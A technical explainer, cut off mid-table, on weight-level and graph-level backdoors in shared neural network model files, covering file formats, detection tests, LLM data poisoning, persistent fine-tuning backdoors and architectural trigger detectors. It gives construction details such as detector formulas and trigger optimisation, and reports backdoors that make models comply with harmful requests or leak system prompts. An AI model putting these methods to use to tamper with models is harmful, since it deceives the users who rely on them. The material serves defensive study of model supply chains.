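# Graph-level and weight-level attacks in neural network model files, and the risks of distributing them

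## What a model file contains and what happens when it is loaded

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned in training, and only partly on rules that a programmer wrote. Training is expensive, so people share trained networks, or models, for others to build on. A shared model is a file or folder of files that may hold the learned numbers, a description of the calculation that uses them, settings, text templates and sometimes program code. An attacker who alters any of these before the model reaches a user can change what the model computes, or what the user's computer does when it opens the file.

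A weight-level attack changes only the learned numbers, while a graph-level attack changes the description of the calculation. Which of them an attacker can carry out depends a good deal on the file format, because only some formats include that description.

### From training to use

While a model is being trained with PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building neural networks, it exists in the computer's memory. It consists of weights and a computational graph (graph for short). The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in arrays called tensors, which can have one dimension (a vector), two (a matrix) or more. The graph is the list of operations that the model performs, together with the way their inputs and outputs connect. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a comparison, is called an operator. In everyday PyTorch work, engineers write Python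 code and the sequence of operations follows from running it, so they don't write out the graph itself.

To share the model, the engineer first saves it from the computer's memory to a file, a step called serialisation. The engineer then uploads the file to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load shared models safely, describes sharing as an exchange between two programs, a saver that writes the file and a loader that reads it, which have to agree on a format.

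The model file that a user downloads is often not the one that the engineer wrote. Someone may have converted it to another format. GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, depends on this step. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, explains that people usually develop a model in PyTorch or another framework and convert it afterwards. Someone unconnected with the engineer may also have quantised the model, meaning that they stored its weights at lower precision to save space, and GGUF has a field for that person's name.

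The loader deserialises the file on the user's machine, rebuilding the model in memory from the bytes on disk. For some formats, this is little more than copying numbers into place. For others, the loader also rebuilds a graph. For PyTorch's older files, it follows instructions in the file that can include calls to Python functions.

A runtime, such as ONNX Runtime or llama.cpp, then executes the loaded model. One software package often does both the loading and the execution, and people use the terms "loader" and "runtime" loosely, but loading finishes before the model computes anything. The runtime is also separate from the file format. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) makes this distinction for ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. ONNX defines how the file is written, ONNX Runtime is one engine that executes it, and the weakness the paper studies is in the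 file.

Before the model runs, it may be compiled, which translates its graph into faster code for particular hardware. The ONNX specification allows a runtime to interpret the graph operator by operator, translate all of it into executable code, implement it in hardware, or mix these methods. PyTorch's `torch.compile` works just in time, while the program is running, and falls back to ordinary Python for any part of the model it cannot trace. `torch.export` works ahead of time and aims to capture the full graph. When the model is compiled on the user's machine, the code that computes its answers is generated there, and the engineer who published the model has never seen it.

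Inference is the last stage: the user supplies an input and the model computes an output.

### A small graph

The graph below has three operators. It multiplies an input by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

```
    x (input)      W (weights)
         \         /
          [MatMul]            operator: multiply
              |      b (weights)
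              |     /
            [Add]             operator: add
              |
            [ReLU]            operator: negatives become zero
              |
          y (output)
```

As a formula, this is y = max(0, xW + b). Suppose x is (2, 1), the rows of W are (1, −2) and (3, 1), and b is (1, 1). Multiplying x by W gives (5, −3), adding b gives (6, −2), and applying ReLU gives (6, 0).

Someone could change that result by altering a weight. If the 3 in W becomes −3, the output is (0, 0). They could also leave every number unchanged and delete the ReLU operator, which makes the output (6, −2). A checksum (a short fingerprint computed from data) over W and b would reveal the altered weight but not the missing operator.

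An ONNX file records such a graph almost as drawn. Each operator is a node that lists the names of its inputs and outputs. The weights are stored in a separate list of "initializers", and nodes refer to them by name. Each node comes after any nodes whose outputs it uses, so the graph cannot contain a loop.

The graph and the learned numbers are less separate than the drawing suggests. A node can also have attributes, which are fixed values that belong to the node itself. The ONNX specification mentions coefficients from training as a common use for them, so some learned numbers may be inside the graph. An attribute can even hold another graph. The `If` operator, for example, contains two smaller graphs and executes one of them, depending on a condition. The same calculation can also be written in more than one way. The worked example in mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* merges multiplication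 and addition into a single operator, `Gemm`, and then applies ReLU. Its graph has a different shape from the drawing above but computes the same kind of function. Anyone who compares two graphs to look for tampering has to allow for legitimate differences like this one.

### What the main formats hold

The table lists seven formats. "Code" here means program code that can run on the user's machine, other than the operators the runtime already has.

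| Format | Weights | Graph | Code | Templates and settings | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch pickle files | Yes | Not as a rule; the Python library supplies the calculation | Yes, through calls to Python functions | Chat template in a separate file | Follows the file's instructions to rebuild Python objects |
| safetensors | Yes | No | No | Text notes in the header; chat template in a separate file | Reads the header, checks the layout, reads the numbers |
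| ONNX | Yes, inside the file or beside it | Yes | No, though a graph may call custom operators that the runtime must supply | Free-form text fields | Reads the graph and weights for the runtime to interpret or compile |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | Yes | The graph is itself a TensorFlow program | Vocabularies and other auxiliary files | Restores the graph, the weights and the auxiliary files |
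| Keras (HDF5 files) | Yes | A list of layers, from which Keras rebuilds the graph | Possible, according to Kellas and colleagues | Layer settings | Rebuilds the layers and fills in the weights |
| GGUF | Yes | No; it names an architecture | No, apart from the template | Vocabulary, settings and chat template, all in the one file | Reads the settings and tensors; the runtime builds the named architecture |
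| PyTorch exported program (.pt2) | Yes | Yes | In some archives, code that a compiler generated | Configuration files and sample inputs | Reads the graph and weights from a zip archive |

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and PyTorch adopted it for models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, and some of those instructions import and call functions. Kellas and colleagues report that since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader by default accepts only a short list of permitted functions. The file normally refers to Python classes by name instead of containing the model's calculation, so the user needs the library that defines those classes.

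Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle and kept the format deliberately simple. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes hold the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file and may include free-form text. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The tensors must account for every byte of that data, and the loader's source code on docs.rs has a specific error for files that break this rule. GGUF runtimes, by contrast, read the byte ranges that the header points to and ignore the rest. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found Windows malware in the unread space after the last tensor.

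The "safe" in safetensors means only that a user can open a file from a stranger without running the stranger's code. The loader does not check the values of the tensors, and the specification allows them to include infinities and entries that are not valid numbers. A file can therefore follow every rule of the format and still contain tampered weights.

A safetensors file has no graph, so the calculation normally comes from the library used to load the model. The graph for a GGUF model also comes from the software that loads it, called the runtime. Every GGUF file must name an architecture, such as `llama`, `falcon` or `mamba`, and give the dimensions it needs, such as the number of layers and the length of text the model was designed to handle. The runtime has its own implementation of each architecture it supports. It uses this to build the graph, then places each tensor according to its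 name.

Neither a safetensors file nor a GGUF file carries a full graph, so an attacker who controls only that file cannot add an operator to the model. However, some GGUF settings can change the calculation within limits set by the runtime's code. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its component networks, and one setting fixes how many. The ggml project lists an embedded computation graph as a possible future extension to GGUF, which would let a runtime execute architectures that it does not itself implement. This would also give GGUF files the graph that graph-level attacks need.

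ONNX and SavedModel files contain the graph. SavedModel is the format used by TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. By TensorFlow's description, a SavedModel contains a complete TensorFlow program and runs without the code that built the model. It is a folder in which one file defines the graph, one subfolder holds the weights, and another holds auxiliary material such as vocabularies. The graph and weights are independent enough that, according to TensorFlow, a SavedModel under the older TensorFlow 1 conventions could hold several graphs that shared one set of weights, for instance one for training and one for serving users. The loader chose between them by a tag.

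An ONNX model can also be split across files, with large tensors in a separate file whose name the loader reads from the model file. The model file may include a checksum for that separate file, but the specification does not require one. Because ONNX files contain a graph, Schulz and colleagues were able to change the behaviour of two language models by adding operators to their graphs, without retraining them.

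Like ONNX and SavedModel, PyTorch's newer exported-program format represents a model's graph as a list of nodes that stand for operations, according to PyTorch's *export.ir_spec.rst*. The archive stores the graph as structured text and each tensor as a separate file of raw data. ExTorch, an independent library for the Elixir programming language, can extract both without Python, according to its documentation. The archive can also contain code, and the sample listing in PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* includes C++ source files from PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler. PyTorch specifies that any sample inputs in the archive are saved with `torch.save`, the pickle-based function that produces ordinary PyTorch model files, so a user who switches to this format to avoid pickle may still encounter it.

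Keras, a library for assembling networks from ready-made layers, for years saved them in HDF5, a general container for numerical data. Kellas and colleagues list both HDF5 and pickle among the formats that permit executable metadata or callbacks during loading. Hugging Face considers HDF5 a much smaller security risk than pickle and mentions only memory bugs. These judgements need not conflict, because Hugging Face appears to have been considering flaws in the software that reads the container, whereas Kellas and colleagues were concerned with what a model file may put into it.

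A file without a graph is protected from graph-level attacks, but other files made from the same model may not be. If somebody loads clean safetensors weights and exports the model to ONNX, the new file contains a graph, and whoever did the conversion could have changed it.

### Four places for tampering

The weights are the only part of a model file that every format in the table contains. An attacker can alter them to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input, called the trigger, activates. The trigger might be a phrase in a prompt or a small pattern in an image. Until it appears, the model may behave as its users expect.

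In formats that include a graph, the graph is the second place an attacker can make changes. The attacker adds, removes or reconnects operators, and can plant a backdoor by including operators that detect its trigger. Researchers also call this an architectural backdoor.

An attack on the loading step happens while the loader is rebuilding the model, so it needs no trigger and doesn't depend on what the model would later compute. It works even if the user never runs the model.

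The fourth place is the metadata, which includes the settings and templates that accompany the weights and the graph. A chat template, for example, is a small program that formats a conversation into the text given to a language model. Düzgün found malicious chat templates in models on Hugging Face. GGUF stores the template inside the model file. Models in safetensors or PyTorch formats usually store it in a separate file, so a user who inspects only the weight file will not see it.

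## Where a backdoor can sit: in the weights or in the graph

A model is a function f(x) = G(x; θ), where x is the input, G is the graph, and θ (theta) is the full set of weights.

Suppose the untampered model is G(x; θ), where G is the graph, x is the input and θ is the weights. A weight-level attack replaces θ with θ′ and leaves the graph alone, so the user receives G(x; θ′). A graph-level attack replaces G with G′ and leaves the weights alone, so the user receives G′(x; θ). An attacker who controls the whole file can do both.

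This definition depends only on which part of the delivered model differs from the honest one, not on how the attacker changed it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the training code that computes the loss (a measure of the model's errors, which training tries to reduce). Their code created poisoned examples during training and added the model's errors on them to the loss. It left the model's architecture unchanged, so the backdoor was in the weights even though the attack was on source code.

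### Three tests

Three tests can show which part of a model contains a backdoor.

- **Swap:** load the suspect weights into a trusted graph, then load trusted weights into the suspect graph. The backdoor goes with whichever part contains it.
- **Retrain:** keep the suspect graph, re-initialise the weights (replace them all with fresh random values) and train again on clean data. This destroys a weight-level backdoor, while a graph-level one can survive.
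- **Hash:** compute one fingerprint over the tensors and another over the graph, and compare both with those of a trusted copy.

### The same backdoor built two ways

Imagine a model that scores loan applications. It takes two whole numbers, a and b, and computes 2a − b + 0.5. A positive score means approval and a negative score means rejection. (The 0.5 ensures that the score is never exactly zero.) The honest graph also contains three spare ReLU units, so its full formula is

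score = 2a − b + 0.5 + v₁·relu(a + c₁) + v₂·relu(a + c₂) + v₃·relu(a + c₃)

In the clean model, v₁, v₂ and v₃ are all zero, and the spare units contribute nothing. The attacker wants the model to add 100 to the score whenever a is 7.

In the graph-level version, the attacker leaves every weight unchanged and adds a comparison operator that outputs 1 if a = 7 and 0 otherwise. Further operators multiply this output by 100 and add the product to the score.

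In the weight-level version, the attacker adds no operators. They set the three c values to −6, −7 and −8, and the three v values to 100, −200 and 100. The spare units now compute

100·[relu(a − 6) − 2·relu(a − 7) + relu(a − 8)]

All three terms are zero when a is 6 or less. When a is 7, the bracket is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. When a is 8, it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the terms also cancel for larger values.

| Input (a, b) | Honest model | Graph-level version | Weight-level version |
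|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 100·0 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 100·[0 − 0 + 0] = 1.5 |
| (7, 20) | 14 − 20 + 0.5 = −5.5 | −5.5 + 100·1 = 94.5 | −5.5 + 100·[1 − 0 + 0] = 94.5 |

The two backdoored models agree on every pair of whole numbers, so nobody could tell them apart by trying inputs. (With fractions they would differ. At a = 6.5 the ReLU version adds 50 and the comparison adds nothing.) The tests do separate them:

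| Test | Graph-level version | Weight-level version |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect weights in trusted graph | (7, 20) scores −5.5; backdoor gone | (7, 20) scores 94.5; backdoor present |
| Trusted weights in suspect graph | (7, 20) scores 94.5; backdoor present | (7, 20) scores −5.5; backdoor gone |
| Re-initialise and retrain | Comparison still there | Backdoor gone |
| Hash of the tensors | Matches trusted copy | Differs |
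| Hash of the graph | Differs | Matches trusted copy |

A backdoor that disappears after retraining was not necessarily in the weights, because retraining can also disable one in the graph. If the clean data include applications with a = 7, retraining may adjust the weights to cancel the added 100, which the three spare units could do with v values of −100, 200 and −100. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, found that retraining disabled some of their own graph-level backdoors in this way.

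The other two tests are more reliable but need something trusted to compare with. A trusted graph for a well-known architecture is usually easy to find, because standard libraries include one. Loading the suspect weights into it removes a graph-level backdoor with almost no effort. Trusted weights are much harder to find, because someone has to train them.

### How attackers plant a backdoor in the weights

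The classic method is to poison the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers users who pay someone else to train a model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images and labels those images with the answer they want. Ordinary training then fits the weights to both the clean and the poisoned examples. Starting with a classifier for handwritten digits, the paper shows that a backdoored network can match the best clean networks on the user's own test data, yet fail on inputs the attacker chooses.

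An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this by hand in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, without using the original training data or changing the network's structure. They needed only 50 to 250 sample inputs, while they say traditional poisoning requires 5–20% of the training data. The work took minutes for standard networks and about an hour for a complex one.

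Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each attack, they trained 50 models and kept the most effective one. The poisoned model classified 81.2% of normal images correctly, almost the same as a clean model (81.4%), but only 10.1% of images with the trigger, which is no better than guessing. The hand-edited model classified 77.0% of normal images and 19.6% of images with the trigger correctly, so editing reduced normal accuracy more and produced a weaker backdoor.

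An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large language model as a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

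Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. However, producing gibberish or dropping a refusal is fairly simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data.

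### Whether these backdoors survive fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune the models they download. Fine-tuning adjusts the attacker's weights, so it is a much weaker remedy for a backdoor than retraining from random weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The poisoned backdoor faded slowly, while the hand-edited one was gone after a single pass through the data. In a separate experiment, they reset the weights of backdoored models to random values and retrained them on photographs of faces. Neither weight-level backdoor had any effect after this, but a graph-level backdoor survived.

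The evidence on whether backdoors in language models survive further training is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

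Those backdoors were not designed to survive fine-tuning. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that representative existing attacks lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, and developed a more persistent one. Their method relies on gradients, which determine the direction in which training moves the weights. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the user's clean task and g_b the gradient of the loss on the backdoor task. One small step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights by −η·g_c, where η is the step size, and this changes the backdoor loss by roughly −η·(g_b · g_c). If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so the backdoor loss goes down and the user's own training strengthens the backdoor.

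Cui and colleagues therefore searched for trigger words that make the two gradients point in similar directions. They measured the gradients at the model's last layer, because comparing them over billions of weights is impractical. On a dataset of film reviews, an ordinary trigger gave a similarity of 0.20, where 1 means identical directions, and fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. The optimised trigger gave a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. They report that over 99% of the effect persisted across models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The method works only if the fine-tuned model remains good at the task for which the attacker optimised the trigger.

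A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning without showing up in the usual performance checks. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that is triggered by the length of the input and reveals the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned model that never had the backdoor.

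A defender can go further than ordinary fine-tuning by planting a second, known backdoor in a model that already has an unknown one, then training the model to ignore the known trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on language models that act through software tools, for example by sending emails or transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Others survived in full or in part, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all of these. However, traces of the original trigger remained in the intermediate layers of one model they examined, and when a model had several original backdoors, planting the new one erased only about 36% of them.

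### Constants and adapters

The distinction between G and θ is harder to apply when the graph itself contains numbers. Suppose an attacker inserts operators that add a fixed vector to one of the model's hidden layers when they detect a trigger. The vector may have thousands of entries, and the attacker may have found it by training, so it looks like ordinary weights. In an ONNX file, the attacker could store it inside a node or in the list of initializers with the real weights. Storing it in the initializers changes both hashes. Under the swap test, the backdoor is graph-level wherever the file stores the vector, because a trusted graph has no operator that reads it.

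Conversely, a benign ONNX graph may contain a learned vector as a node attribute, and an attacker may change only its values. No operator or connection has changed, so this is a weight-level attack, even though only the graph hash reveals it. Retraining might not remove the change either, if the training program updates only the numbers stored as tensors. It makes sense to count every learned number as part of θ, wherever it is stored, and to check and reset constants along with the tensors.

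Low-rank adapters raise a similar problem. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. In place of a new version of a weight matrix W, it supplies two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes

y = xW + (xA)B = x(W + AB)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, in which A has eight columns and B has eight rows, holds 65,536. People often share the adapter as a separate file.

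If someone merges an adapter into the model by replacing W with W + AB, any backdoor in it is weight-level. If the adapter stays separate, the graph has an extra branch and the original weights still match their published hash. But the branch only multiplies and adds, and it does nothing when B is zero. The harm comes from the numbers in A and B, so the backdoor is still weight-level, and the right baseline is a graph with an adapter that has no backdoor in the same place. An "adapter" that added a comparison operator to the graph would be a graph-level attack.

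Backdoor researchers already use adapters. Huang and colleagues used them alongside full fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes applying a single adapter to an already backdoored programming agent to strengthen the backdoor and help it survive later training. A user who verifies only the base model's weights would not notice a malicious adapter.

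### The "undetectable" backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues

Researchers disagree about whether one theoretical result concerns backdoors in the weights or in the graph. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to build backdoors that, in a precise sense, no efficient procedure can detect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe this work as adding an extra component to the network's definition, while the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes it as undetectable editing of weights. Each description fits one of the two main constructions in the 2022 paper.

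One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The attacker adds a component beside an honest classifier h that treats one part of every input x as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, this component overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise the user gets h(x). Only the holder of the secret key can create an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing existing ones doesn't help anyone else make a new one.

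This is a graph-level backdoor, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues say. The weights of h are unchanged, and deleting the added component restores the honest model. But whether an attack changed the graph depends on what architecture was expected, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build the signature check from ordinary neural-network units. A user who had no particular architecture in mind might see only a somewhat larger network. If the agreed architecture had enough spare units, an attacker could in principle write the check into the weights of those units, as in the loan example.

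The other construction leaves the graph alone. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training algorithm draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which depends on a secret vector k. For every gᵢ, the product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns and reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k brings the sum to 3.6 and the cosine to −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the model's answer does too.

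Childress and colleagues are right that the backdoor here is in the weights, but "edited" is a little misleading, because the attacker tampers with the random numbers before training and does not alter the trained model. Re-initialising every weight with untampered random numbers would remove the backdoor, but retraining only the output weights would not, because the construction works with any method of training them.

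"Undetectable" has a technical meaning in this work, and it differs between the constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues define it relative to a particular training algorithm. Let h be a model from that algorithm and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

| Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem grows. In other words, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing which kind of model it has received.

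The signature backdoor meets this standard only for tests that query the model without looking inside it, which Goldwasser and colleagues call black-box undetectability. They say that someone who inspects the network may well find the added component. The random-features backdoor is white-box undetectable, meaning that a test can examine every weight and all the training data and still miss it. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

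The white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the method used to train most modern networks. The signature backdoor usually does survive it, because the added component has no effect on ordinary inputs and so there is nothing for training to correct. In the white-box case, anyone who sees a single input before and after the attacker changes it can recover k by subtracting one version from the other. The definition also assumes that the defender has no honest copy of the same model, since an ordinary hash comparison would show that the weights differ.

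The result also does not carry over to backdoors made by poisoning data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger condition is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. However, the argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, which an attacker can make difficult by choosing a rare trigger.

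## Backdoors built into the computational graph

A backdoor in the graph has three parts: a trigger detector, a path, and an effect. The detector computes a signal that is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. The path carries this signal to a later point in the model, where it produces the effect by changing the calculation. In the loan example, the comparison with 7 was the detector, the extra connection was the path, and the added 100 was the effect.

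If none of these parts has learned parameters, changing the model's weights cannot delete the backdoor. Training may still adjust the weights to compensate for it, and most of the early research concerned how an attacker could prevent that.

### The checkerboard backdoor

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. In their threat model, the attacker publishes a model definition, the code that lists a model's layers and connections, and other people reuse it. The attacker may use only common components and cannot run other code on the user's machine. Once the user has the model, the attacker can't change the weights or choose which ones are trained.

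The paper illustrates the attack with AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet begins with convolutional layers, which pass small learned filters over the image, and ends with fully connected layers, which turn the result into a class. Between them is a pooling layer that averages neighbouring values to shrink the data to a fixed size. Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced this layer with a malicious version and connected it directly to the original image. The connection has to start at the image because the convolutional layers' output depends on their weights, and an attacker who doesn't know the future weights can't predict what the trigger will look like after those layers.

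Their first detector responded to a block of white pixels, three wide and three high. Ordinary photographs also contain white patches, so it sometimes fired by accident. The improved version responds to a 3 × 3 checkerboard, which is much rarer:

A = avgpool((e^(βx) − δ)^α) · avgpool((e^(−βx) − δ)^α)

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and avgpool averages over a 3 × 3 region. The attacker picks the constants α, β and δ. White pixels make the first factor large and black pixels make the second large, so the product is large only where a region contains both.

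The paper's simpler detector used β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10. With these values, a white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and 0.01 to the second, and a black pixel does the reverse. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives factors of about 124.7 and 99.7, so A is roughly 12,400. An all-white region gives about 2.3, and a uniform mid-grey one gives 0. The malicious layer adds the detector's output to the normal pooled values. An output in the thousands is so much larger than these values that later layers can no longer recognise the image.

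### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested three settings. In the first, the user runs the attacker's model unchanged. The table adds the graph-level backdoor to their CIFAR-10 results for the two weight-level attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
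| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Checkerboard detector in the graph | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The graph-level backdoor and poisoning both reduce the model's accuracy to chance, but poisoning lowers normal accuracy slightly less. An attacker who expects people to use the model unchanged gains nothing here by altering the graph instead.

The difference appears in the second setting, where the user changes the weights by fine-tuning the German traffic sign classifier on Belgian signs. The graph-level backdoor kept working throughout, outlasting both weight-level ones. Accuracy on triggered images fluctuated slightly because the class that the model assigned to all of them occasionally changed during training.

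The third setting is retraining from random weights, which only the graph-level backdoor survived. Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained the model 50 times for each attack on photographs of twelve celebrities. With the graph-level backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance level, and in one example the model classified every triggered face as Will Smith. The backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on images without the trigger.

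The backdoor survives retraining for two reasons. First, the detector has no weights, so resetting the model's weights doesn't affect it. Second, clean training images almost never contain the checkerboard, so the detector's output stays small during training and causes few errors for training to correct. If the detector often fired by accident, training might cancel its output.

In their June 2022 preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded from this that a backdoor needs a path from the input image to the output with no learnable weights that could cancel it. Their own design doesn't quite meet this condition, because its signal enters the middle of the network and then passes through trainable layers. The version published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, relaxes the requirement to allow trainable layers in the path as long as the trigger rarely fires by accident.

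The attack was also untargeted, so it made the model give wrong answers but the attacker couldn't choose which ones. Before training, nothing in the graph distinguishes one class from another, so the attacker can't know which internal values will come to represent "frog" or "car". In a further experiment, Bober-Irizar and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the signal straight to one chosen output. After the model was retrained from scratch, the trigger produced the chosen class 100% of the time. They used untargeted attacks for the rest of the work because the targeted version needs an unusual output layer, which is much easier to notice.

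### Letting a search program find the backdoor

In neural architecture search, a program designs a model's graph by trying many arrangements of operators and keeping those that perform well. The resulting graphs are often irregular and hard to interpret, so a backdoor would be easy to hide in them.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues modified DARTS, an architecture search method, to favour graphs that did worse on triggered images than on normal ones. The search found graphs with this weakness, but it was too slight to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs. The only backdoors that lasted needed impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values where all real ones are positive. Bober-Irizar and colleagues blamed these results on the limited set of connections DARTS can try.

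*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), which extended the checkerboard attack, reports that later work was more successful and credits Pang and colleagues with showing in 2023 that architecture search can discover such backdoors. Childress and colleagues also cite Pang's group for a different risk, which doesn't require a malicious search. Models designed by search tend to be shallower and wider than hand-designed ones, with many connections that skip layers, and in tests they were often more vulnerable to poisoning and other attacks.

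### Detectors for any trigger

Langford and colleagues set out to remove several weaknesses of the checkerboard detector. It worked for only one pattern, and training could sometimes disable it. It also gave a small signal on normal images, such as the 2.3 for a white region, so an attacker had to add the detector before training for the weights to adapt to that signal. Some of its operations weren't available in ONNX.

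They built the detector from logic gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. The expression sign(2 − a − b) computes this for inputs a and b, since sign gives 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. NAND gates alone can implement any yes-or-no test on binary values, so an attacker can build a detector for any pattern. The gates have no trainable parameters.

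An exact detector also makes it possible to prove that a backdoor survives training. Let f(x) be the honest model's output, and let d(x) be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model computes

f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

This equals f(x) when the trigger is absent and zero when it is present, whatever the weights of f. Training can't correct this even if the data include triggered images, because the gradient for the weights of f is also multiplied by 1 − d(x), which is zero for those images. In the loan example, by contrast, the weights could learn to subtract the added 100.

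The proof assumes that the trigger reaches the detector unaltered. Langford and colleagues disrupted their own backdoors by putting a small trainable layer in front of the model and another behind it. The front layer changes the image slightly, so the attacker no longer knows which pattern will activate the detector, although the detector is still in the graph.

An attacker can also add an exact detector to a finished model. Langford and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then loaded its weights into backdoored graphs. Exact detectors left accuracy unchanged, and the worst of the deliberately imprecise ones lowered it to 90.76%. An attacker could therefore add a backdoor to a popular model with good published results and redistribute it with the same weights and nearly the same accuracy.

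### Twelve types of graph-level backdoor

Langford and colleagues classify these backdoors into 12 types (2 × 3 × 2) by how they detect the trigger, how they carry the signal and whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. The detector can rely on fixed numbers stored in the graph or on operators alone, and the signal can take one of three kinds of path.

The choice of path has the most effect on the attacker's work:

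| Path | How the signal travels | Extra running time | Extra lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | On its own branch, which rejoins the model later | 4.3–6.0% | 6–9 |
| Shared, untargeted | Through the model's own layers, by damaging the data there | 3.5–4.4% | 6–8 |
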